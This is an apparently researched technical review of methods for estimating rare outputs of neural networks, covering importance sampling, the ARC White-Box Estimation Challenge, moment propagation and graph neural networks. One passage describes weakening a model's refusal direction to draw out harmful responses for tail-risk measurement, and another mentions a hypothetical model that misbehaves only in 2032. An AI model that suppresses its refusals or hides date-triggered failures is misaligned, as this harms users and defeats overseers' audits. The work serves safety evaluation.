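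QLD saves more samples compared with direct sampling when the event depends more evenly on the two parts. Suppose each part is a single Gaussian number and the event has probability 10^-9. If only one part matters, QLD needs about a billion samples, the same as direct sampling. If one part matters twice as much as the other, it needs about 100,000, and if both matter equally, about 32,000.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It measures the mean and standard deviation of the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, treats the gap as Gaussian, and estimates the probability that the gap reaches zero. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with four parameters fitted to the labels.

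### How well the estimators did

The table gives the average Itakura-Saito loss after correction, where lower is better. The constant is the best single guess for all tokens, and Wu and Hilton use it to represent direct sampling. This slightly understates how well direct sampling does at the top of the probability range, because an event with probability 10^-5 has about a 48% chance of appearing in 65,536 runs.

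| Inputs | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Four-layer model** | | | | | |
| Hexadecimal characters | 2.48 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| Capitalised code words | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Code ending with a colon | 2.93 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| Code starting with "if" | 2.65 | 2.54 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| Screamed capital letters | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.41 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
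| English words | 2.70 | 2.74 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Spanish words | 2.64 | 2.50 | 1.77 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| Lists like "A for American" | 2.50 | 2.19 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.55 |
| **Average over all inputs** | | | | | |
| Four layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| Two layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| One layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |

MHIS was the best method on the four-layer model, but its estimates were rough. Its loss was 1.48, the same as if all its estimates were 11 times too high or all were 3.8 times too low. With a correction fitted to that loss, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about 5 and the constant by a factor of about 14, as measured by squared error in the logarithm.

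ITGIS got worse as the models grew. On lists like "A for American", its loss rose from 0.80 with one layer to 2.30 with four, while MHIS's loss fell from 1.23 to 0.55. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and depending more on interactions between tokens. A learned estimator trained on one-layer models might therefore learn to rely on gradients that are much less informative in deeper ones. But the type of input also matters, since ITGIS beat MHIS on Spanish words at all three model sizes.

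QLD improved with a much larger budget, but its loss levelled off above those of the importance-sampling methods. Its main problem is therefore the assumption that the two parts are independent. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* still favours methods like QLD, because searching for inputs that produce the rare output fails when they are too hard to find. For the same reason, the researchers did not try more advanced sampling methods, which might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS.

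Although the budgets per token are equal, the methods differ in total compute. QLD can use the same 65,536 runs for every target token, while ITGIS and MHIS need new runs for each, so for 256 tokens they each need about 17 million runs. Direct sampling with that many runs would measure probabilities near 10^-5 to within about 8% and would average at least one hit for any token with a probability above 6 × 10^-8. Importance sampling is therefore most useful here for the rarer tokens, or when only a few tokens matter.

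### A learned estimator with three parameters

Several of the methods often returned zero, which has an infinite Itakura-Saito loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each raw estimate x with

ax^c + b,

and chose a, b and c to minimise the loss. On a logarithmic scale, a shifts all the estimates by the same amount and c stretches or compresses the differences between them. Suppose that a method returned 10^-6 for a token with probability 10^-5, and 10^-14 for one with probability 10^-9. With a = 0.01, c = 0.5 and b close to zero, the correction would fix both. The constant b sets a minimum, so a raw estimate of zero becomes b. GLD has its own formula, but for the other three methods this is a learned estimator with one input and three parameters.

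Wu and Hilton fitted a separate correction for each method and input distribution. They do not say whether the three models shared a correction, but they describe fitting it to a set of 256 tokens, which suggests that each model had its own. To check for overfitting, they used leave-one-out cross-validation, measuring the loss on each token after fitting the correction to the other 255. The table gives the averages of these losses. GLD did slightly worse than the constant on English words with the four-layer model, which is possible only because each token was left out of the fit used to test it.

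Wu and Hilton give no losses without the correction, so it is hard to tell how much it changed the results. But we can measure how much the raw estimates add to the correction. A correction that ignores them is a constant, which has a loss of 2.62 on the four-layer model. Using the MHIS estimates lowers the loss to 1.48.

The cross-validation shows that the correction works on new tokens for the same model and distribution. That has little practical value, since anyone with the 4.3 billion runs needed to fit it has already counted all the other tokens. The correction would be more useful if it transferred to other distributions or models, but Wu and Hilton did not test this. Their code is public, so someone could fit the correction on seven distributions and test it on the eighth, or fit it on the two smaller models and test it on the largest.

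On lists like "A for American", the best temperature for ITGIS was 0.45 with one layer, 0.30 with two and 3.34 with four. The last value may be mostly noise, because ITGIS barely beat the constant there. The best temperatures for MHIS varied less, at 1.00, 0.67 and 0.67, so a correction for MHIS might carry over better.

A correction fitted this way also depends on how the tokens were chosen. All of them had measured probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and the minimum b reflects that range. If b were 10^-7, an event with probability 10^-15 and an impossible event would both get estimates of at least 10^-7. A safety audit would need to tell these two apart, but the test set contains no tokens of either kind.

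### Estimates for larger models

Running larger models billions of times per label takes too much compute, but several papers from 2026 estimate the probabilities of rare outputs with far fewer runs. Most of them only reach tail probabilities much larger than those a learned estimator would need.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's responses to estimate the probability that a second model judges a response harmful. They fix the prompt and sample the response at random, whereas Wu and Hilton varied the input. Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, gave harmful responses to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it chose the most likely token at every step. With 10,000 random responses per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

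To find such responses faster, Angell and colleagues weaken the model's tendency to refuse. They find a direction in its activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it while the model writes. They then apply the usual importance-sampling weights to the harmful responses. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can also blend the modified model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few words. On five models, this matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

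The direct samples can confirm these estimates only down to about 10^-4, or one harmful response in 10,000. A measured probability of 10^-3, based on ten harmful responses, has a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful responses. Angell and colleagues report much lower estimates, including 5.0 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4, but nobody has checked these. At that probability, 800 billion responses would be needed to expect four harmful ones.

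I would not use such an estimate as a label. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that importance sampling has to cover every region where failures occur, and that finding those regions usually requires the information the sampling is supposed to provide. Suppose nine-tenths of the probability of harm comes from a kind of response that the altered model writes only once in 100,000 tries. A thousand samples would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would typically be about ten times too low, with no sign of the error. The judge can also distort the estimate. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in a million, an estimate of 10^-6 may consist entirely of those false positives.

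Smaller models let researchers check estimates for rarer outputs. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Their method cuts a story at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours difficult text. They repeat this with increasingly strong preferences and combine the results into one distribution. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Many of the hardest texts were one syllable repeated over and over.

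When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are likely of the right order of magnitude. That could be accurate enough for a training set spanning many orders of magnitude, and the model is small enough to retrain many times. However, their method needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. Readability provides one, but many yes-or-no events do not.

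Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use such a score to estimate how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens, when they can only query the model. Their method, subset simulation, starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It varies these to get 900 new prompts whose responses are at least as long as the shortest of those 100 responses, then selects again. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, until enough responses reach 20,000 tokens to count directly.

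The lowest estimate was 2.3 × 10^-4, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lower limit of 6,000 tokens. It took 3,700 queries, whereas direct sampling would need about 430,000 for a 10% error. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only within the range they checked by direct sampling. The prompts are also artificial, and the vocabulary of a separate small model determines which tokens appear in them. Changing that model changed the input distribution, which altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

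In principle, subset simulation could supply much rarer labels. Reaching 10^-9 would take nine factors of 0.1, or about 8,200 runs. If the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 9.5% for each factor and about 28% for the product, which is better than Wu and Hilton's labels at that probability. I doubt it would work this well in practice. The varied prompts are not independent, and the 100 survivors of an early round may all lead to the same kind of failure while another kind disappears. MHIS also works by moving towards inputs with a higher score, and its typical error on a four-layer model was a factor of five. But subset simulation would be easy to test on Wu and Hilton's tokens, using the target's logit as the score.

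Extrapolation avoids the search. Schwarzer and Niekum analyse a method that takes the ten highest risk scores in a test set, plots the logarithm of how often each score is exceeded, and extends a straight line through these points to rarer events. They find that it usually overestimates risk, which is the safer error. It can underestimate risk when the test set misses a rare type of input with a high failure rate, as it could for Hilton's model that misbehaves only in 2032. Labels made this way would therefore be least reliable for the hidden failures that matter most, and an estimator trained on them would learn the same straight-line extrapolation.

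## A learned estimator trained on 500,000 random networks

In August 2026 Keenan Pepper wrote up an entry to the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest that ARC runs with AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning competitions. He trained an estimator on 500,000 random ReLU networks to predict the average activation of each output neuron from a network's weights. The labels are averages estimated by sampling, which take much less computation than labels for rare events. They include no tail probabilities, so the work tests only one part of the approach, whether fitting to many networks can improve on formulas that people derived by hand.

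### The contest

Phase 1 opened on 18 June 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Its networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, no bias terms, and random weights with mean 0 and variance 2/256. The inputs were independent standard normal numbers. Contestants had to predict the average output of every neuron in the last layer, and their score (lower is better) was

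mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation used and B is a budget of 2.72 × 10^11 arithmetic operations per network.

An entry that uses a tenth of the budget or less gets the full tenfold discount. One run of the network takes about 4.2 million operations, so a tenth of the budget is enough for about 6,500 random inputs. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) points out that running more does not improve the score, because doubling the number of inputs halves the squared error but doubles the computation.

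The reference answers are averages over a billion random inputs, so each has a standard error of about 1/30,000 of the neuron's standard deviation, which is small enough for this purpose.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to start with random networks and work up to trained ones, such as the small networks in its AlgZoo.

### Moment propagation, layer by layer

Most entries that avoided sampling started from moment propagation. The version that tracks means and covariances begins with the input distribution's mean vector μ = 0 and covariance matrix Σ = I, then applies four steps at each layer. In these steps, Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density, and σ_i² is the i-th diagonal entry of Σ after step 1.

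1. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix W, replacing μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
2. Treat each neuron's input as Gaussian. Its mean after the ReLU is then m_i = μ_i Φ(μ_i/σ_i) + σ_i φ(μ_i/σ_i).
3. Compute its variance after the ReLU, which is (μ_i² + σ_i²) Φ(μ_i/σ_i) + μ_i σ_i φ(μ_i/σ_i) − m_i².
4. Multiply the covariance between neurons i and j by Φ(μ_i/σ_i) Φ(μ_j/σ_j), the product of their probabilities of being active.

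The first layer's means are exact because its inputs are Gaussian, so errors begin in the second layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), where x1 and x2 are independent and standard normal. This difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.826, so step 2 gives an average output of 0.826 × φ(0) = 0.329. The true average is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. A neuron in a wide layer adds up hundreds of terms, which makes its input much closer to Gaussian and the error much smaller.

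Higher cumulants can correct part of the remaining error. If a neuron's input has skewness γ, the leading correction to its mean output is −(γ/6) μ φ(μ/σ). In the example, the skewness is zero, so this correction is zero too, but the corresponding term for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313.

These corrections use the skewness at every layer. Computing it after the next weight matrix requires the third cumulants of all triples of neurons. For 256 neurons, these form an array of 256³, or about 17 million, numbers.

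### Where depth defeats it

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a large enough width n, their best algorithm reaches a given error about n times faster than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracks fourth cumulants did worse than sampling.

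The algorithm's accuracy depends on treating variances separately from covariances. The covariance between two different neurons is small in a wide layer, so an approximation like the one in step 4 adds little error. A neuron's own variance does not shrink with width, so step 3 computes it exactly for a Gaussian input. When Wu and colleagues removed this exact calculation and a related adjustment, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

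Depth is harder to handle because each layer adds an approximation error and passes on the errors from earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture an error bound proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Their measurements up to 12 layers roughly agree with this. Sampling error does not grow with depth in this way.

The contestant James Henry (jamesrahenry) compared simple covariance propagation, without fitted corrections, with sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic, to find where one becomes more accurate than the other. He posted the results in reply to Pepper's *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026). The table gives the ratio of the two methods' median errors at some of the sizes he tried. Values below 1 mean that moment propagation had the smaller median error.

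| Depth | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The Phase 1 networks (width 256, depth 32) are almost exactly at the crossover. However, covariance propagation on these networks uses only as much arithmetic as 512 samples, and the scoring rule allows about 6,500 samples without penalty. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, plain sampling with 5,000 inputs had a mean squared error of 1.17 × 10^-5, compared with 8.37 × 10^-5 for covariance propagation. A moment method needed much better corrections to compete in Phase 1, and Pepper tried to learn them from data.

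### Pepper's estimator

Pepper released a dataset of 500,000 random networks of the Phase 1 size and kept 499,000 for training. Each label is an average over about two million (2^21) evenly spread inputs. This method, quasi-Monte Carlo, is usually more accurate than random sampling. Labelling the whole set took about 10^12 network runs. Labelling the same number of events of probability 10^-9 to within 10% would take about 50,000 times as many runs. The dataset leaves out the weights, which would fill about four terabytes, and a program regenerates each network from a stored seed.

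The estimator is moment propagation with learned corrections inside it. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes the estimator and its failures. Claude Opus 5, an AI model that Pepper lists as a co-author, wrote the paper's text and produced many of its measurements.

From layer to layer, the estimator carries the neurons' means, their 256 by 256 matrix of second moments (the averages of products of two activations), and 32 more numbers per neuron whose meaning it learns in training. It also needs information about third cumulants, but updating the full array would take 1.4 to 3.4 times the contest's budget. Pepper therefore keeps only the cumulants in which one neuron appears twice, which fit in another 256 by 256 matrix. Updating this matrix takes about 1.5% of the budget, but its entries are less accurate. In the deeper layers, they account for about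 50% of the variation in the true values, whereas the full array accounts for 93%.

At each layer, the estimator

1. multiplies the means and second moments by the weights;
2. estimates each neuron's skewness and fourth cumulant, partly with learned functions;
3. computes the means after the ReLU, including the corrections for these two quantities;
4. updates the second moments, using the third-cumulant matrix to correct each pair; and
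5. adds learned corrections to the second-moment and third-cumulant matrices.

The learned parts have about 392,000 parameters in total. Pepper trained them together by running the estimator through all 32 layers, comparing its final means with the labels, and passing the error back through every step. Because the error measured only the final means, the learned corrections could improve those while leaving the intermediate quantities wrong.

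A training run processed eight networks at a time for 24,000 steps and took about three and a half hours on one graphics card. Training was unstable. Only one run in five finished without producing infinite or undefined numbers at the full learning rate, compared with three in four at 60% of that rate.

On the contest's 50 public networks, the estimator's mean squared error was 1.50 × 10^-5, a typical error of about 0.004 for neurons whose squared activation averages about 1. On other sets of new networks, it was between 1.63 and 1.70 × 10^-5, so the estimator had not just memorized its training examples. Noise in the training labels contributes about 1.2 × 10^-8, less than a thousandth of the estimator's error, so exact labels would not have helped here.

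More networks apparently would not have helped either. The submitted version came from step 2,999 of the training run, when it had been trained on at most 24,000 networks, or about 5% of the set. Later steps lowered the error on the training data but not on new networks.

Pepper reports that the learned parts reduced the error by a factor of 4.8. That figure compares the full estimator with the same estimator with its learned parts switched off, which has an error of 7.82 × 10^-5. But training had adapted the remaining formulas to work with the learned parts. Covariance propagation designed to work without corrections has an error of 5.91 × 10^-5, so the improvement over a hand-designed estimator is closer to a factor of four.

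### An unused component and a less accurate matrix

The most elaborate learned part was an attention component. It passed information between the neurons in a layer, then corrected the second moments for an eighth of the pairs. This used 61% of the entry's computation. After the contest phase ended, Pepper switched the component off, and the error on 100 test networks rose from 1.6325 × 10^-5 to 1.6329 × 10^-5. Training had reduced the component's output almost to zero. Without the component, the entry would have used less than a tenth of the computing budget, and its score would have improved from 1.95 × 10^-6 to 1.50 × 10^-6.

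Other corrections may have made this component redundant, or correcting one pair in eight may have been too sparse to be useful. Retraining with the attention component as the only correction would distinguish between these explanations, but Pepper did not run that experiment.

The most valuable learned part was much simpler. It corrects the second-moment matrix using only 16 learned patterns, and it took 2.3% of the computation. Removing it made the error 3.5 times larger. Removing both it and the similar correction to the third-cumulant matrix made the error only 2.3 times larger, so the third-cumulant correction increases the error when the second-moment correction is absent.

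Pepper compared the second-moment matrix with the true one and found that this simple correction increased the matrix's error, most of which lay in a single direction. The final means still improved because the added error offset errors elsewhere in the calculation. Supplying the true second moments to an estimator trained with this correction raised its error from 1.82 × 10^-5 to 2.50 × 10^-5.

That would matter for rare outputs, because a tail probability is very sensitive to the variance, as in the linear networks with known probabilities. Wu and colleagues turned their method into an estimator of tail probabilities by replacing the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. One could do the same with Pepper's estimator, but an estimator trained only on averages can have low training error and badly wrong variances. End-to-end training could fix this only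 if the labels included variances or tail probabilities.

### Supplying the true means and covariances

Pepper also built a smaller dataset of 10,000 networks with second, third and fourth moments measured over 100 million inputs. These measurements let him replace parts of the estimator's internal state with nearly exact values at every layer and see how much the final error fell. The table shows the results for an estimator of the same design.

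| Values supplied at every layer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.09 × 10^-5 |
| True means | 2.02 × 10^-5 |
| True second moments | 6.4 × 10^-6 |
| True means and second moments | 8.1 × 10^-7 |
| True third-cumulant matrix | 7.0 × 10^-6 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, with as much arithmetic as the submitted estimator used, has an error of 3.8 × 10^-6, so the submitted estimator was 3.9 times worse than sampling. Deleting its unused attention component would reduce that factor to 1.35. An estimator with perfect means and covariances would be 4.7 times better than sampling. These comparisons favor the estimators, because a sampler can save time by skipping neurons that never fire. Against such a sampler, the submitted estimator would be 7.9 times worse, or 2.5 times worse without the attention component.

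The formulas are therefore good enough, and most of the error comes from inaccurate means and covariances. Another test suggests that inaccurate higher cumulants also cause error. When Pepper supplied each neuron's true skewness and fourth cumulant to a version without learned parts, that version's error fell from 1.06 × 10^-4 to 2.1 × 10^-7. The contest's compute limit rules out the full third-cumulant array, but someone auditing a single network might have enough compute for it.

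The hand-derived formulas also greatly reduce the amount of training data needed. Pepper trained a network with 49 million parameters to predict the averages directly from the weights, without moment propagation. After training on 15,000 networks, its error was 9.3 × 10^-4, about 55 times that of the combined estimator. He extrapolates that training on a million networks would reduce the error to about 2 × 10^-4, which is still worse than covariance propagation without any learning.

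### Other learned corrections

Scaling the final means from covariance propagation by one fitted number can work nearly as well as using Pepper's 392,000 parameters. pscamillo (2026), in *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, found that covariance propagation systematically overestimates these means. Multiplying them by 0.992 reduces the squared error about threefold, according to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), Henry's survey of the published entries. Nobody has derived this factor from theory.

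Henry (2026), *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, applied a correction at each layer and got a raw mean squared error of 5.89 × 10^-6, lower than Pepper's. According to the survey, these corrections gave an 8.4-fold improvement over the uncorrected method, and they worked because Henry fitted them to the errors that arose when the estimator ran with the corrections in place. Pepper's end-to-end training has the same property.

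A correction fitted to one layer in isolation can make the final estimate less accurate, because errors in successive layers partly cancel. Suppose one layer makes a mean 0.010 too high and the next layer's approximation lowers it by 0.008, leaving an error of 0.002. Correcting only the first layer leaves an error of −0.008. In a real example from *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, replacing the approximate formula for covariances after the ReLU with one that is exact for Gaussian inputs made the final means less accurate.

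Pepper saw something similar with third cumulants. A corrector trained separately to improve the third-cumulant matrix raised the share of variation explained from 48% to 75%, but adding it to the trained estimator increased the final error from 2.09 × 10^-5 to about 2.5 × 10^-5. Retraining the whole system with the corrector included reduced the error only to 1.98 × 10^-5.

Most corrections that entrants added to a finished estimator failed on new networks, according to Henry's survey. One entrant's nonlinear correction made the error 3.5 times larger outside the data used to fit it. Another entrant trained decision trees on some networks and tested them on others, and the predictions got slightly worse. Corrections that adapted a setting to each network often helped on the training networks but not on new ones. One learned corrector reduced the error by a factor of 2.3, but its author needed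 a factor of about 17. The survey covers only entrants who chose to publish, and its best example of a successful correction is Henry's own entry. However, Pepper's independent results support Henry's explanation.

The table compares some of the Phase 1 scores. Team Puffi modified ARC's moment method and added fitted coefficients (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, 2026). The team's best entry instead runs the network on a carefully arranged set of inputs and uses a fitted correction to reduce the remaining error (Team Puffi, *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026).

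| Entry | What the entrant fitted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| pscamillo | One scale factor | 2.45 × 10^-6 |
| Pepper | 392,000 parameters | 1.95 × 10^-6 |
| Henry | Corrections at each layer | 1.77 × 10^-6 |
| Team Puffi, moment method | Coefficients in the formulas | about 1.65 × 10^-6 |
| *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* | Nothing (improved sampling) | 2.9 × 10^-7 |
| Team Puffi, best entry | A correction to structured sampling | 9.1 × 10^-8 |

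Henry's score is worse than you would expect from his raw error because his estimator used 30% of the compute budget after the organisers changed how they counted computation. All these scores are on public networks.

### A different size

For Phase 2 the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and raised the budget about eightfold. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says that variations on sampling had tended to win Phase 1, and that wider, shallower networks should make moment methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture by Wu and colleagues holds, this eightfold drop reduces the error of a third-order method by a factor of 8³ = 512. Only interim standings are available, because submissions close on 17 October 2026 and, according to a participant, the winners will be announced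 on 15 November.

Judging by those standings, the change has had a large effect. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026) describes a third-order moment method that ranked around tenth on 10 September with a score of 5.4 × 10^-9. Plain sampling scores about 1.2 × 10^-6 at this size, more than 200 times worse.

This method relied less on fitting than Pepper's did. Tracking fourth cumulants in full would have taken too much compute, but 504aldo found that one important part of them was nearly proportional to the covariance matrix at each layer. To approximate this part with little compute, 504aldo ran the more compute-intensive calculation on eight networks and fitted a formula with sixteen constants to its internal values. Using the formula roughly halved the error. Someone could use the same approach for tail probabilities, where a slow, accurate method might supply labels that sampling cannot.

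Learned corrections to the final output reduced 504aldo's error by a factor of only 1.01. The correction had access only to features that take little compute, and these had almost no correlation with the remaining error. Phase 1 was a more favourable setting for a learned corrector because the formulas there made a large systematic error that a single number could partly fix.

One of 504aldo's failed experiments comes closest to testing transfer between sizes. 504aldo rebuilt a moment-based method that Team Puffi had developed for Phase 1, including a correction with 144 fitted constants, and ran it at the Phase 2 size. The error was 9.8 × 10^-7, about 46 times that of 504aldo's own method, and the fitted correction reduced it by only 7%. The experiment is weak evidence about how well the constants transfer, because it is unclear whether 504aldo refitted them and most of the error came from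 leaving out third cumulants that involve three different neurons.

pscamillo's factor of 0.992 allows a rough calculation. With these random weights, the squared activations average about 1, and most of that comes from the squared means. An error of 0.8% in scale therefore adds about 6 × 10^-5 to the mean squared error. In Phase 2, the total error of covariance propagation without the factor is only 3.9 × 10^-6, so its scale can be off by at most about 0.2%. Multiplying its predictions by 0.992 would make the error at least seven times larger. The factor works well on new networks of the size for which pscamillo fitted it, but would do serious harm at the new size.

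Pepper's corrections could fail in the same way, since they offset errors specific to networks of width 256 and depth 32. There seems to be no published test of them at another size. Such a test should be feasible because most of the learned parts work on individual neurons or pairs of neurons and could in principle run on a wider layer. Pepper's dataset also records average activations at every layer, so it contains labels for networks of every depth up to 32. The public Phase 2 networks could then be used to test a change in both width and depth.

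## Learned estimators for small graphical models and logical formulas

Researchers have tried the same method on graphical models and logical formulas instead of neural networks. They compute exact answers for small problems, train a network on these answers, and test it on larger problems. Their results give some idea of how much accuracy an estimator loses when the problems grow or change in kind.

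### Graphical models and belief propagation

A graphical model describes a probability distribution over many variables as a product of factors, each of which depends on only a few of the variables:

p(x) = (1/Z) × f_1(x) × f_2(x) × … × f_m(x).

The partition function Z is the sum of this product over all settings of the variables. Dividing the product by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A marginal probability is the probability that one variable has a particular value, whatever values the others have.

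Suppose a graphical model has three variables, A, B and C, each 0 or 1. Every pair has a factor that equals 3 if the two values agree and 1 if they differ. A also has its own factor, which equals 2 if A = 1 and 1 if A = 0. The setting with three ones has weight 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54, and the other three settings with A = 1 have weight 2 × 3 = 6 each. The settings with A = 0 have half these weights, 27 for three zeros and 3 for each of the others. The sum of all the weights, Z, is 54 + 18 + 27 + 9 = 108. The marginal probability of A = 1 is 72/108, or 0.67, and that of B = 1 is 66/108, or 0.61.

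With n binary variables, this sum has 2^n terms. Belief propagation avoids it by passing messages between neighbouring variables. A message lists, for each value of the receiving variable, the total weight of everything on the sender's side. If B and C had no factor between them, the message from A to B would be 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for B = 1 and 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 for B = 0, which gives the correct marginal of 7/12 for B = 1. *A Bregman ADMM for Bethe variational problem* (2025) notes that belief propagation always reaches the exact marginals on a tree (a graph without loops) but may not converge on a graph with loops.

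In the triangle, the algorithm settles on the wrong values, 0.71 for A and 0.64 for B. A's bias toward 1 passes through B and C and returns to A, where the algorithm counts it again as new evidence.

A graph neural network (GNN) passes messages between the nodes of a graph, as belief propagation does, but it learns the formulas instead of using fixed ones. It keeps a vector for each node. In each round, every node adds up the messages from its neighbours and updates its vector. Small neural networks compute the messages and updates, with the same weights at every node, so a trained GNN can run on a graph of any size.

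These problems are closely related to estimating rare outputs because the probability of an event equals Z_E/Z, where Z_E is the sum over only those settings in which the event happens. An estimator that predicts ln Z accurately enough can therefore estimate the logarithm of any event's probability by predicting ln Z_E and ln Z and subtracting the second from the first.

### From nine variables to sixteen

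Yoon, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks*, trained GNNs to predict marginals. They trained on graphical models with nine binary variables, so they could compute exact labels by enumerating all 512 settings. They used 13 graph structures, from trees to fully connected graphs, and drew random factors 100 times for each, which gave 1,300 training models.

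They then tested the GNNs on the same kinds of structures with 16 variables, again with exact labels. On graphs with many loops, the GNNs' average error (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and estimated marginals) was less than a tenth of belief propagation's. Belief propagation did better on graphs with a single loop, and one of the two GNN designs lost its advantage on nearly fully connected graphs. Belief propagation and the GNNs were less accurate with 16 variables than with nine.

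Yoon and colleagues also changed the graph structure, using random graphs from sparse to dense. The GNNs still beat belief propagation at both sizes, though all methods got worse as the graphs became larger or denser. The interaction strengths always came from the same distribution as in training, so the experiment does not show how the GNNs would handle stronger interactions.

### Belief propagation with learned corrections

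*Belief Propagation Neural Networks* (Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) keeps more of the original algorithm. Belief propagation often oscillates, and the usual remedy is damping, which moves each message only part of the way to its new value. A belief propagation neural network (BPNN) replaces the fixed fraction with a learned function that adjusts all the changes together. If this function satisfies a simple condition, the BPNN can only settle where belief propagation could also settle, so it gives exact answers on trees whatever its parameters. A more flexible version also learns to compute ln Z from the results, but gives up some of these guarantees.

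One experiment used 10 by 10 grids in which neighbouring variables tend to agree. The junction tree algorithm computed the exact ln Z for 50 training grids. It merges variables into groups until the groups form a tree, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, which is manageable for a grid this narrow. On 50 new grids, belief propagation did not converge on six. On the other 44, its root mean squared error in ln Z was 7.20, or a factor of about 1,300 in Z, while the BPNN's was 0.97, or a factor of 2.6.

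Another BPNN, also trained on 50 small grids, stayed more accurate than belief propagation on 14 by 14 grids and on grids whose factors came from ranges two or ten times wider than in training. A standard GNN did about as well as this BPNN on grids like those in training but much worse on the others. Kuck and colleagues plotted these errors without giving numbers, but they did report numbers for a second experiment, on community detection.

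Here each node of a random graph belongs to one of two hidden communities, and links are more common within a community than between the two. The variables are the nodes' communities, and every pair of nodes has a factor because a missing link is also evidence. Training used 300 problems, made from ten 15-node graphs by assigning one node at a time to each of the two communities. The exact labels again came from the junction tree algorithm. The table gives the root mean squared error in ln Z.

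| Test graphs | Belief propagation | Standard GNN | BPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nodes, same settings as in training | 11.1 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| 15 nodes, six other settings for communities and links | 9.0 to 16.8 | 9.2 to 16.8 | 4.1 to 6.6 |
| 16 nodes | 13.9 | 15.1 | 7.1 |
| 18 nodes | 15.8 | 20.9 | 10.5 |
| 20 nodes | 19.4 | 28.3 | 15.2 |

Changing the interactions raised the BPNN's error by at most 60%, whereas increasing the number of nodes by a third multiplied it by 3.7. Part of that increase came from the problems being harder, since belief propagation, which involves no training, also got worse. But the BPNN's advantage shrank too. Its error had been 2.7 times smaller than belief propagation's, and on the larger graphs it was only 1.3 times smaller. The standard GNN was worse than belief propagation on all the larger graphs. Kuck and colleagues tested each setting on only four or five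 graphs, so small differences between rows mean little.

### Counting the solutions of formulas

A logical formula can also be written as a graphical model. If each clause is a factor that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, then the partition function Z is the number of solutions. Dividing Z by 2^n gives the probability that n fair random bits satisfy the formula. Belief propagation usually fails to converge on such problems because so many settings have weight zero.

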